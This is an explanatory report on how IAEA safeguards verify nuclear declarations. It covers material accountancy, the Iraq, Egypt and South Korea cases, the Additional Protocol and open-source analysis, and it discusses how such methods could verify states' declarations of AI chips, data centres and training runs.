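# IAEA safeguards based on open sources and trade data, and their use as a model for verifying AI development

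## What do nuclear inspectors verify, and why are declarations not enough?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Vienna. States set it up in 1957 to spread the civilian uses of nuclear energy and to verify that states do not use nuclear material and technology for weapons. The measures it uses for this verification are called safeguards. The IAEA had about 270 safeguards inspectors around 2020, according to the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*. They belong to a Secretariat of about 2,500 people. A Board of Governors from 35 member states oversees the Secretariat and can report a state to the UN Security Council for breaking its obligations.

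Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and used nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 seals and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. Inspectors use cameras and seals to monitor material that states have reported. Satellite images can also show places that no state has reported, which the IAEA began to look for in earnest only after what it found in Iraq in 1991.

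The obligation to accept safeguards comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all its nuclear material under IAEA verification. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to open to the IAEA, under voluntary offers. This matters for any comparison with AI because most developers of the leading AI models work in the United States and China, and neither country has ever accepted comprehensive safeguards.

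All the comprehensive agreements follow one model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call INFCIRC/153. A state that signs one accepts safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities", which roughly means natural uranium and thorium, plus plutonium and enriched uranium. The state must run a national accounting system for this material and report its stocks, its movements and the design of its facilities. Mines and ore-processing works are exempt, and for uranium not yet pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, the state reports only imports and exports. The model text also requires the IAEA to request only the information it needs.

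### Counting what a state has declared

Material accountancy works like a stocktake in a warehouse. The state divides its nuclear plants into material balance areas. East Germany's agreement, in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1972), defines such an area as one where it is possible to determine the quantity in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the whole stock inside. The operator keeps a running book for each area. From time to time the operator also takes a physical inventory, and the gap between book and inventory is the material unaccounted for:

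material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts + production − shipments − losses) − counted stock

Suppose a plutonium store starts the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg. Its records should then show 110 kg. If the count comes to 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Every measurement has some error, so the gap does not necessarily mean theft, and the model agreement requires the IAEA to report the limits of accuracy with the amount unaccounted for. Inspectors test the state's figures with their own measurements and random sampling instead of repeating the whole count, and they use seals and cameras to show whether anyone moved material between visits.

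The IAEA also judges how serious a loss of material is by comparing it with the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which one cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. The Department of Energy's booklet lists this as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The closer a material is to use in a weapon, the sooner the IAEA aims to detect a loss: within a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months if that material has been in a reactor, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

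### Iraq

Iraq was a party to the NPT with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre near Baghdad twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists what Iraq had declared there: two research reactors, a small fuel fabrication laboratory and a store. Together they occupied little more than a quarter of the site. A speaker who helped prepare the 1991 inspections recalls, in an account on a training website of the US laboratory PNNL, that earlier inspectors were taken under heavy escort to only two or three facilities. Earth banks 30 to 40 metres high, built to protect against air attack, blocked their view of what lay behind.

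In its statement for 1990, the IAEA reported, as in earlier years, no sign that any state had diverted a significant amount of safeguarded material. Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* reproduces the statement.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA inspection rights in April 1991 that went far beyond any safeguards agreement. The first team arrived in May and located most of the safeguarded fuel, some of which the Iraqis had buried in farmland during the bombing. It found no proof of a secret programme, but Thorne reports that it noticed an enormous electrical supply and many identical distribution cabinets at Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers. Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs outside Tuwaitha and taking them away. Veterans of the American wartime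 bomb project studied the team's pictures of Tarmiya. The discs were magnets for calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes electromagnetically, and the second team caught nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment out of the back of a military camp.

On 7 July Iraq declared three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. Some of the uranium had come from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and some was a by-product of making phosphate fertiliser. Ten tonnes of natural uranium count as one significant quantity, so Iraq had declared almost forty, though none of it could have been used in a bomb without first being enriched or irradiated in a reactor. In September inspectors seized documents on the design of a nuclear weapon. Mayhew cites an estimate that Iraq could have had a weapon by the autumn of 1993.

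Baute, who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline IRAQ* (2004) that most of Iraq's secret nuclear work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the same site the inspectors had been visiting.

Declared material was also at risk of diversion. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq later admitted planning to divert all its safeguarded highly enriched uranium after the routine inspection of November 1990, and to have metal ready for a weapon by April 1991. The next inventory check would probably have revealed the diversion, but perhaps too late. Even frequent checks of declared material would not have revealed the calutrons, because Iraq had not declared them.

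### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it covers everything the state had to declare. Iraq's reports on the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha seem to have been correct, but they were a very incomplete account of its nuclear work.

Counting declared material cannot show whether a state also has undeclared material. Accountancy compares the amount of declared material in the state's books with a physical count of it. Undeclared material is in neither figure, so they match equally well whether the state has none or 400 tonnes. Better scales and more frequent visits only make the count of declared material more accurate.

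Checks on declared material sometimes reveal undeclared activity. If a state supplies a secret plant from a declared store, some of the store's material will be unaccounted for. Measurements of declared material can also contradict the history that the state gives for it. In North Korea in 1992, Mayhew recounts, the IAEA's checks on the country's first declaration indicated that it had reprocessed more spent fuel (that is, dissolved it to extract plutonium) than it had admitted. But a state that mines or buys uranium without declaring it, as Iraq did, may leave no such discrepancy. A declaration is also complete only if nothing undeclared exists anywhere in the country, which no measurement can prove. The IAEA can only look in the places where undeclared work would probably leave signs, and become more confident as it continues to find none.

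Experts have disagreed about whether the IAEA had the right to look beyond declared material before 1991. Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, in *IAEA Safeguards*, hold that the IAEA focused on declared material out of habit and that the law never required this. The Board of Governors agreed in February 1992, confirming that the IAEA must provide assurance that declarations are both correct and complete. Mayhew also agrees, but reports the view of Valery Bytchkov, a safeguards specialist, that the detailed procedures in the model agreement came from an older, facility-by-facility system, so checking a whole state required a new legal instrument. The word "all" in the model agreement supports Hibbs and colleagues on the IAEA's right to look, but Bytchkov has a point about the procedures. According to Mayhew, the only procedure the text spells out for checking completeness is the special inspection,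 which the IAEA had formally invoked three times before 1992, always at declared locations.

The IAEA changed its practice quickly for an international organisation. In its statement for 1991 it conceded that "non-compliance with agreements could occur without detection", especially at undeclared facilities. In December 1993 it began Programme 93+2, a two-year effort to find remedies. In 1995 the Board approved the resulting measures that needed no new authority. The rest went into the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997, a further agreement under which a state declares more and gives inspectors wider access. Each state decides whether to conclude one.

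The IAEA had planned its checks facility by facility. As it gained new powers, it also began to identify the technically feasible steps by which each state could obtain material for a bomb, through declared or undeclared work, and to plan its checks around these acquisition paths. It called this the state-level concept from its report for 2004 onwards.

Baute argues that with a fuller declaration from Iraq, information from other governments and the "quite numerous open sources in the late 1980s", the IAEA would have known more about Iraq's intentions before the invasion of Kuwait. He may be right, but he was writing with hindsight and in the IAEA's own magazine. Thorne, who was much closer to the events, remembered years of press speculation but no hard information. Their accounts probably differ because nobody at the IAEA was then putting together the available information on Iraq.

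For many states, the IAEA still cannot confirm that declarations are complete as well as correct. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the IAEA's statement for 2025, counts 182 states with comprehensive agreements in force, 138 of which also have an Additional Protocol. For 75 of those 138, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For the other 63, it could conclude this only for declared material, because it had not finished assessing whether there was any undeclared material.

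### What "secretly building frontier AI" would mean

An AI agreement that relied on states' own reports would have the same problem. Explaining how requires a few terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train such a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers inside it, using enormous quantities of data and thousands of specialised chips at once. Compute is the computing work this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication; the word can also mean the hardware itself. Because chips differ in speed, analysts express a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power. A hundred thousand chips at half the speed of an H100 make 50,000 H100-equivalents.

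The amount of computing work that chips do depends on how long they run. If 10,000 H100-equivalents each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's peak rate, they perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. In theory, half as many chips could do the same work in 180 days. A state could therefore break a limit on the size of a training run while respecting a limit on chips, or the reverse.

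A state "secretly building frontier AI" might be doing any of three things. The first is holding more AI chips than it has reported, in use or in storage. Iraq's unreported uranium is the nearest nuclear parallel. Chips leave factories and many cross borders, so production and trade records could in principle reveal chips the state had not declared.

It might instead run an undeclared data centre, with or without undeclared chips inside. A large data centre needs a building, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity, and much of this is visible from outside. Inspectors noticed that the power supply at Tarmiya did not fit the site's declared purpose, which is an encouraging precedent, but they were on the ground in a defeated country. The precedent of Tuwaitha is discouraging, because an undeclared hall on a declared campus could pass for another part of the campus.

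A state might also carry out a forbidden training run in a declared data centre. Its list of chips and buildings would be accurate and complete, and the breach would lie entirely in how operators used them. Outside information is weakest in this case, because the same machines may draw much the same power whether they are training a forbidden model or doing permitted work. A leak might reveal the run, as might the later appearance of a model that no declared run could explain. Otherwise, detecting it would require access to the site or instruments inside it.

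No international agreement in force requires a state to declare its AI chips, data centres or training runs, or to let anyone verify them, though researchers have proposed such agreements. For AI, then, "undeclared" can only describe something that a hypothetical agreement would require the state to report.

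## How does the IAEA reach a conclusion about a whole state?

Once a year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state where it applies safeguards. The evidence comes from a state evaluation group, a team in the IAEA's Department of Safeguards that follows one country year-round. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the group the task of assessing whether everything the IAEA knows about the state is consistent, given what the state has promised. The IAEA calls this continuing comparison "state evaluation" and wrote its first state evaluation report in 1995.

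The group receives three streams of information. The state provides accounting reports, facility designs, answers to questions and, if it has an Additional Protocol, further declarations. Inspectors bring back measurements, camera recordings and environmental samples. An inspector typically takes a sample by wiping a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the particles that stick to it. A speck of uranium too small to see can show that someone enriched uranium beyond the declared level, or that a machine was already contaminated when it arrived from another country. Xinhua reported nearly 1,000 samples for 2025. The third stream consists of open-source information, trade records, and whatever other governments choose to pass on, including intelligence.

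In 2014 the IAEA expected the overwhelming majority of its information to keep coming from states and from its own activities. But a single piece of outside information, such as a satellite image of a building the state never mentioned, can matter more than many accounting reports. Outside information can also be mistaken, or planted by a government that wants a particular result, so the IAEA has committed to reviewing and validating it and to asking the state for an explanation where appropriate.

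Some inconsistencies are visible in the state's papers alone. For example, if a state is doubling its uranium output but plans no new reactors and reports no exports, the extra uranium is unexplained. The group also compares the papers with inspectors' results, for instance by checking whether spent fuel is as radioactive as the reactor's operating records imply. It then compares them with outside information, such as a laboratory's publications on isotope separation when the state has declared no such research. Many mismatches probably have ordinary causes, like a typing error or a ministry that forgot to ask one of its institutes.

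### What a state declares under the Additional Protocol

Without an Additional Protocol, a state reports mainly on nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Article 2 of the Protocol extends reporting to work that involves no nuclear material. Under Article 3, the state must submit its first declaration within 180 days and update it each May. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) cover both articles.

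The first item is research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from the uranium mine to the reactor and on to reprocessing or waste). A state must describe this work, even where it uses no nuclear material, if the government funds, authorises or controls it or has someone carry it out on its behalf. The state must also make "every reasonable effort" to report private research, but only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the treatment of certain radioactive waste.

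The state must supply a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, including the building's use and its contents if they aren't obvious from that use. Under this rule, Iraq would have had to either describe the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha or make a false written declaration.

Annex I lists fifteen manufacturing activities, including making rotor tubes for centrifuges, producing heavy water or nuclear-grade graphite, and building hot cells, the shielded rooms in which people handle intensely radioactive material by remote control. The state reports the location and scale of each activity. Annex II lists equipment and non-nuclear materials designed for nuclear use. A state reports its exports of these every quarter, with the quantity and destination, but reports imports only when the IAEA asks it to confirm them. Neither list covers most ordinary industrial machines that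 could also serve a nuclear programme, which is one reason the IAEA also looks at trade data.

Article 2 also applies to the early stages of the fuel cycle, which the comprehensive agreement covers only lightly. The state gives the location and capacity of its uranium mines and their combined yearly output, and reports larger stocks of uranium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. It also reports imports of such uranium once they total more than ten tonnes in a year, so splitting a shipment does not avoid the duty. The state also describes its approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, which analysts can compare with later events. If a state announces a fuel plant in year three, purchases for a fuel plant in year four need no special explanation.

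None of the five nuclear-weapon states had to accept these measures. The US State Department's article-by-article analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, says that a strong Model Protocol was "critically dependent" on the US being willing to accept its measures voluntarily. The department was arguing for an American protocol at the time, but the claim is plausible because other states with large nuclear industries did not want burdens that their American competitors escaped.

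### The physical model

An analyst has to know what a declaration should contain to notice what is missing from it. In the 1990s, the IAEA therefore compiled a reference work called the physical model, with help from experts from member states. It describes each known process for carrying out each step of the nuclear fuel cycle. For enrichment, for instance, it has separate descriptions of gas centrifuges, lasers and electromagnetic separation, the method used in Iraq's calutrons. Each description lists indicators, the observable signs of that process: special equipment, materials, by-products, buildings, skills and training.

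The model grades each indicator as strong, medium or weak, depending on how specifically it points to the process. A strong indicator hardly ever occurs without the process, a weak one has many other possible causes, and a medium one falls in between. For example, a purpose-made rotor tube would be a strong indicator of a centrifuge plant. A machine that can shape such tubes would be closer to medium, because aerospace firms buy it too. A large vacuum pump would be weak, because many industries use such pumps.

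The grades are verbal, but an example with invented numbers shows why they matter. Suppose analysts start by thinking there is a 1% chance that a state has a secret enrichment plant. An indicator that is 200 times as likely to appear if the plant exists as if it doesn't raises the chance to about 67%. One that is only three times as likely raises it to about 3%. Three of these weak indicators would raise it to about 21% if they were independent of one another, but they often aren't. For example, a new chemical factory could explain the pumps, the power line and the recruitment of chemists.

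Strong indicators can be hard to find. In Iraq, the oversized power supply at Tarmiya was a fairly weak indicator but easy to notice, while the calutron magnets, an extremely strong one, were underground. The indicators visible from outside a country are usually weak, so not observing a strong one is little evidence that the activity is absent.

### Acquisition path analysis

Acquisition path analysis applies the physical model, which is the same for every state, to a particular state. The paths end at the material needed for a weapon, so the analysis does not cover the design and construction of the weapon itself. In this analysis, the IAEA also does not judge whether the state wants a weapon. It can therefore use the same procedure for every state with a comprehensive agreement, but it spends some effort on paths that a particular government would almost certainly never take.

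The IAEA gives the example of a state with a declared plant for converting uranium and a declared research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the plant, shape it into targets in a hidden workshop, irradiate the targets in the declared reactor to make plutonium, and extract the plutonium at another hidden site. The IAEA sets a separate technical objective of detecting each of these four steps. Each objective serves one of three aims that the IAEA has in all states with comprehensive agreements: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state.

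This replaced a more mechanical approach. From the 1980s the IAEA had used the Safeguards Criteria, which listed the activities inspectors should carry out at each type of facility. The lists were also based on analysis of possible diversions, but they contained only the activities. By the IAEA's own account, this made the work focus more on completing activities than on achieving their purpose.

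Inspectors have an advantage because they need to detect only one step on a path. If each of four steps carried an independent 30% chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. But the state chooses the path, so an IAEA that watched three paths closely and neglected a fourth would have spent most of its money on paths the state could avoid.

#### An invented example

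This example uses an invented state that has an Additional Protocol, two uranium mines and a mill that turns the ore into concentrate. It also has a research reactor that runs on imported fuel enriched to just under 20%, and its unused fuel contains 140 kg of uranium. The state has declared no conversion, enrichment or reprocessing. The times below are also invented, and are round figures to make the reasoning easier to follow.

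| Path | Undeclared steps | Time | Checks that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium from the declared reactor | Hold back concentrate from the mill; make targets; irradiate them; extract the plutonium in hidden hot cells | 4½ years, 4 of them for irradiation | Cameras and short-notice visits at the reactor; comparison of its operating records with its fuel; samples from any hot cells |
| Highly enriched uranium from mined uranium | Hold back concentrate; convert it to a gas; build and run a centrifuge plant; turn the product into metal | 6 years, 5 of them to build the plant | Comparison of mine output with declarations; searches for centrifuge research, purchases and unexplained buildings |
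| Highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel | Build the same centrifuge plant; divert the unused fuel; convert and enrich it; turn the product into metal | 5 years to build, then about 2 months from the diversion | The same search for a centrifuge plant; more frequent counts of the fuel, with seals on the store |

A state that makes plutonium in its declared reactor carries out the slowest step, four years of irradiation, in a building that inspectors already visit. They have many chances to notice targets that should not be there, so much of the inspection effort for this path should go to the reactor.

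A state could secretly enrich mined uranium without using any facility under full accounting. A few tonnes of concentrate could go missing from the mill without showing up as "material unaccounted for", because detailed accounting starts only once the uranium is purer. The Protocol requires states to report mine production but explicitly does not require detailed accounts. To detect this route, the IAEA depends heavily on outside information and on access to places without declared nuclear material.

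Enriching natural uranium to just under 20% takes roughly nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapon grade. If a state already had a hidden enrichment plant, its stored reactor fuel at that level would be only weeks or months from use in a weapon, and the IAEA's usual one-year target for detecting a loss of such fuel would be far too slow. Evidence of centrifuge work in one part of the country is therefore a reason to count the fuel more often in another, even if the fuel accounts are perfect. When the IAEA planned safeguards facility by facility, it had no good way to make that connection.

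From the analysis the IAEA writes a safeguards approach for the state and a plan for each year. It may adjust how often and how intensively it uses its existing rights, but gains no new ones. Its tailoring can draw on only six factors:

- the type of agreement and the last conclusion drawn
- the state's fuel cycle and technical capabilities
- the capabilities of its national accounting system
- the IAEA's ability to use particular measures there
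- the nature of the state's cooperation
- the IAEA's past experience in the state

The IAEA describes the list as exhaustive and the factors as objective, assurances aimed at governments that feared political judgements.

### When something does not fit

Suppose the group following the invented state finds two papers by engineers at a government institute on the vibration of fast-spinning carbon-fibre tubes. Centrifuge designers study this problem, and the state has declared no enrichment research. The IAEA first writes to the government to ask for an explanation. The government replies that the institute is developing flywheels to store energy for the electricity grid. This is quite possible, and the group might accept it if the institute has a flywheel to show and an electricity company that wants to buy it.

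If the answer leaves doubts, the IAEA can request complementary access, a visit under the Additional Protocol. It must give written notice and its reasons at least 24 hours ahead. When inspectors are already at a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check, they need to give only two hours' notice to visit any other place on that site, and in exceptional circumstances they may give less. A state could drive away a crate of rotors within a day, but it probably couldn't clean every particle of enriched uranium out of a workshop, so environmental sampling is especially useful on these visits.

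The right of access has limits. The Protocol forbids the IAEA to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors may visit nuclear sites, mines and certain stores selectively, to check that nothing undeclared is there. They may visit other locations of declared research and manufacturing only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. The IAEA must let the state explain itself before asking for access on those grounds, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

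The institute in the example does not appear in any declaration. The IAEA may still request access to it, as it may to any location, but inspectors must start there by taking environmental samples. If the samples do not resolve the question, they may look around and measure radiation. A state that cannot provide access must try to satisfy the IAEA at a neighbouring location or by other means. The state may also ask for managed access at any location, which lets it cover equipment or keep inspectors out of certain rooms to protect commercial secrets or sensitive nuclear know-how, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

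If a state has no Additional Protocol, or if doubts remain after these steps, the comprehensive agreement itself provides for special inspections. The IAEA may carry one out if it considers the state's information and explanations inadequate for it to meet its responsibilities. It must first consult the state. If they disagree about whether the inspection is necessary, the Board of Governors can end the dispute by deciding that the state must act urgently. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared reprocessing waste. North Korea refused, and within two months the Board had reported it to the Security Council. The IAEA has very rarely used special inspections, presumably because any government would see a request for one as an accusation.

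The Secretariat takes disputes it cannot resolve to the Board. The current example is Iran, whose exchange with the IAEA appears in the Director General's report to the Board. On 2 February 2026, Iran wrote that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). Four days later, the IAEA asked for access to check the design of an enrichment plant, a visit it had called off in June 2025.

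None of these steps allows inspectors to enter a building against a government's will. But the Board can report a state to the Security Council without proving that the state has diverted material. The model agreement requires only that the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". A state that shuts out inspectors can therefore give the Board grounds for a report even if they find nothing.

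### The broader conclusion

For most states in most years, the process does not go that far. The IAEA draws its conclusion once it has completed the activities it considers necessary, dealt with the anomalies, questions and inconsistencies it identified, and found nothing it judges to be a safeguards concern. The conclusion's scope depends on the state's agreements and on how far the evaluation has progressed.

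The strongest conclusion the IAEA can reach about a state is the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". Only states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol are eligible. According to a table by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), the conclusion rests on two findings: the IAEA has seen no indication that the state diverted declared material, and no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

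The IAEA also reported roughly "no indication" for 1990, when Iraq was enriching uranium in secret. Its searches have improved since then, but the wording has the same logical weakness, because finding nothing is weak evidence if the search was unlikely to find something. The IAEA claims to provide credible assurance and says that absolute assurance is impossible. Outsiders can't easily judge how credible the assurance is for a given country, since the IAEA publishes its conclusions but keeps the state evaluations confidential.

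The IAEA drew its first broader conclusion in 1999. The number of states with the conclusion has barely changed in recent years. JAEA's table shows 74 for 2023 and 75 for 2024, and the IAEA's latest statement gives 75 for 2025. According to the IAEA, Morocco received the conclusion for the first time in 2024. The IAEA decides again each year, and a state can lose the conclusion through no fault of its own. In June 2026 the EU regretted that Ukraine had again gone without it because conditions beyond Ukraine's control kept the IAEA from verifying some material that Ukraine had declared. The IAEA found no sign of wrongdoing there.

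El Balad reports that the IAEA's conclusion for 2025 covered only declared material in another 32 states, which have a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol. Eleven more states received no conclusion. They have little or no nuclear activity and an old form of the small quantities protocol, which suspends most ordinary safeguards procedures. The Board approved a stricter version in 2005, and four states switched to it during 2025. The IAEA now says that, so long after the change, it can no longer draw conclusions for states that keep the original. For the five nuclear-weapon states, the conclusion covers only material in facilities selected for safeguards. JAEA counts ten such facilities for 2024.

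Governments value the broader conclusion as a mark of good standing. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) presents the United Arab Emirates' fourth broader conclusion as the IAEA's highest assurance. The conclusion also allows the IAEA to move a state to integrated safeguards, a lighter combination of measures that 71 of the 75 states with a broader conclusion had in 2024. The clearest example is spent reactor fuel, which contains plutonium that nobody can use without a reprocessing plant. If the IAEA is confident that the state has no hidden reprocessing plant, it can aim to detect a loss of spent fuel within a year instead of three months. Short-notice and random inspections partly make up for the missing visits. But if the state did have a hidden plant, the IAEA would have relaxed its checks on the material that the plant needed.

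## What does the IAEA learn from open sources and scientific papers?

In the invented example above, two papers on fast-spinning carbon-fibre tubes led the IAEA to question the government. An analyst had to find them among the millions of papers that scientists publish each year, then notice that the state had declared no such research. These papers are open-source information, which anyone may lawfully obtain, free or for a fee. The term also covers news reports, patents, tenders, commercial satellite images and customs data, though analysts use separate methods for customs data.

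### The Open Source Information System

The IAEA has collected this material since the mid-1990s in an internal database, the Open Source Information System (OSIS). At first, staff did most of the work manually, searching the web, saving pages as PDF files and running scripts to load them into the database (Skoeld, Courbon and Spence, *OSIS 2.0*, 2018). In early 2018 the IAEA launched a new version, built in-house, that automates these steps.

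*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA currently collects and reviews open-source information. Software searches the web for chosen keywords about the nuclear fuel cycle. It retrieves news, government publications, company announcements, journal articles, blogs and social media posts, adding new items twice a day. It tags each item with the country, the author or publisher, the stage of the fuel cycle and, if there is one, the facility. It also predicts how relevant the item is to safeguards. An analyst then reads the item, corrects any wrong tags, and confirms or discards it.

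Each analyst covers a set of countries and may spend from five minutes to an hour a day reviewing the items that the software presents. At a minute per item, that is five to sixty items a day across all of those countries, so the order in which the items appear matters a great deal.

*Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009) describes how the IAEA used open-source information when the three worked there. Analysts sent the most urgent items to the Department of Safeguards in a daily e-mail newsletter. They also compiled more than 100 "state files" a year for the annual evaluations, covering a country's politics, economy and laws as well as its nuclear technology. They made smaller collections to prepare for inspections and complementary access, or to answer a single question about a state.

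Ordinary search engines reach only a small part of the information the IAEA wants, so it also pays for scientific and technical databases. It gets outside help with news in many languages. *Tools for Trade Analysis and Open Source Information Monitoring for Nonproliferation* (Cojazzi, Versino and Wolfart, 2014) describes a multilingual news monitor that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, set up partly to make this work faster.

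### Comparing papers with declared research

The IAEA can use scientific papers to check whether a state's research declaration under the Additional Protocol is complete. Scientists' careers depend on publishing, so they often write about small experiments, such as those in isotope separation, that journalists seldom cover.

Suppose a state has declared enrichment research at one institute. An analyst can search for enrichment papers by researchers in that country and set aside those from the declared institute. Some of the remaining papers will be theoretical, and the Protocol exempts theoretical and basic research, as well as work on medical or agricultural uses. For the rest, the authors' addresses show where they worked, and co-authors may lead the analyst to other institutes. The acknowledgements often name the funder, which shows whether the Protocol's wider reporting duty for government-funded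 research applies. Patents name an owner who thinks a process is worth protecting. Records of funded projects can show who is working together before they have results to publish.

*Supporting the Additional Protocol declarations on nuclear research and technology* (Sevini, Caponetti and colleagues, 2021) presents TIM Dual-Use, a tool for such searches that the Joint Research Centre developed with the University of Liège. TIM stands for Tools for Innovation Monitoring, and "dual-use" refers to goods and knowledge with both civil and military uses. The tool covers more than 45 million scientific publications in the Scopus database, more than 22 million patents from over 90 patent authorities, and EU-funded research projects. The documents go back to 1996.

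For each item on the EU's list of controlled dual-use goods, the developers wrote a query that combines keywords with AND, OR and NOT. The software looks for these words in fields such as titles and abstracts. It then merges different spellings of an organisation's name, locates the organisation, and draws a network of who has worked with whom. A query on making centrifuge rotor tubes or assembling centrifuges returned 485 documents from 1996 to 2020, on average fewer than twenty a year, so one specialist could read them all. About 38% were journal papers, 34% patents and 28% conference papers.

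Sevini and colleagues recommend the tool first to national authorities, which may not know everyone in their country who does declarable research. They suggest that the IAEA could also use it to check the declarations it receives. But the tool leaves out publications without a title and abstract in English, and everything from before 1996.

Keyword searches also miss papers that use other words. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale et al., 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US, describes this as a basic limit of the IAEA's own literature searches. The two papers in the invented example might discuss composite cylinders without mentioning a centrifuge. An analyst might have a better chance of finding them through a co-author who had once published on uranium enrichment. But many scientists share a name, so an apparent link between two authors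 may be false. The tools that US national laboratories are developing for this work include software to tell such authors apart, according to *Applying Natural Language Processing Techniques to International Safeguards*.

### Egypt, 2004–2005

In 2004, publications by current and former staff of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority led the IAEA to suspect that the country had unreported nuclear material and experiments. Egypt had no Additional Protocol, but its comprehensive agreement was enough for the IAEA to pursue the matter.

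The Director General reported the results to the Board in February 2005. *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* (Goldschmidt, 2009) lists the main items that Egypt had failed to declare, including 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride (a compound used to make uranium metal and the gas that enrichment plants need), 3 kg of uranium metal, 9.5 kg of thorium compounds, and fuel rods enriched to 10%. Egyptian scientists had dissolved some of this fuel in undeclared experiments. They had also irradiated uranium and thorium targets in a reactor and dissolved them in three laboratories.

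The tetrafluoride and the metal together amount to less than 1% of a significant quantity of natural uranium. The experiments were more worrying, since dissolving irradiated uranium is an early step in extracting plutonium. The Director General called Egypt's failures "a matter of concern". Egypt attributed them to differing interpretations of its obligations. According to the Arms Control Association, inspectors found no indication of a weapons programme, and their findings up to then were consistent with Egypt's account.

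The case took years to settle. In 2004, Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority told the IAEA that it lacked the power to control all nuclear work in the country. A presidential decree gave the Authority more power in 2006, and it then searched the whole country, according to Al Arabiya's *IAEA finds high-enriched uranium traces in Egypt*. The search turned up more unreported material, including several items of depleted uranium. The staff publications had therefore led the IAEA to part of the unreported material, and Egypt found more once the Authority had the power to search for it.

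In its report for 2008, the IAEA said the issues from 2005 were "no longer outstanding". It also said that samples taken at the Inshas nuclear centre in 2007 and 2008 contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Egypt suggested that the particles had come in on contaminated transport containers. The IAEA could not identify the source and was still investigating in November 2010, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Cairo worries as IAEA probes enriched uranium find*.

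Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's Department of Safeguards, saw no grounds to conclude that Egypt had deliberately evaded its obligations, but he criticised the IAEA. It had declared the old issues settled without publishing Egypt's explanations or the results from the earlier samples, and it had waited until 2009 to tell the Board about the particles. His criticism is reasonable because outsiders cannot judge how well the literature search worked if they never learn how the inquiry ended.

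### South Korea, 2004

South Korea also admitted undeclared nuclear work in 2004, but the literature played a small part in that case. The IAEA Director General's report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), covers four activities that came to light in different ways.

| Undeclared work | When | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment of uranium, to 0.72% | 1979–1981 | An IAEA question based on open sources; South Korea answered in October 2004 |
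| Plutonium separation | 1982 | Environmental samples from 1997 onwards; South Korea admitted it in March 2004 |
| Production of about 154 kg of natural uranium metal | 1980s | Inspectors' follow-up visits from August 2004 |
| Laser enrichment of uranium, to 10% on average and up to 77% | 2000 | South Korea's first declaration under the Additional Protocol, in August 2004 |

Laser enrichment was the most serious of the four because of the level of enrichment it reached, although it yielded only 200 milligrams. The IAEA asked to visit the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003, but South Korea refused both times. Its Additional Protocol entered into force in February 2004 and inspectors visited the centre in March, but South Korea would not let them take environmental samples until it had submitted its declaration. It still maintained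 that the laser research involved no nuclear material.

The institute told its own ministry about the experiments only in late June, as the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports. The declaration was due in mid-August.

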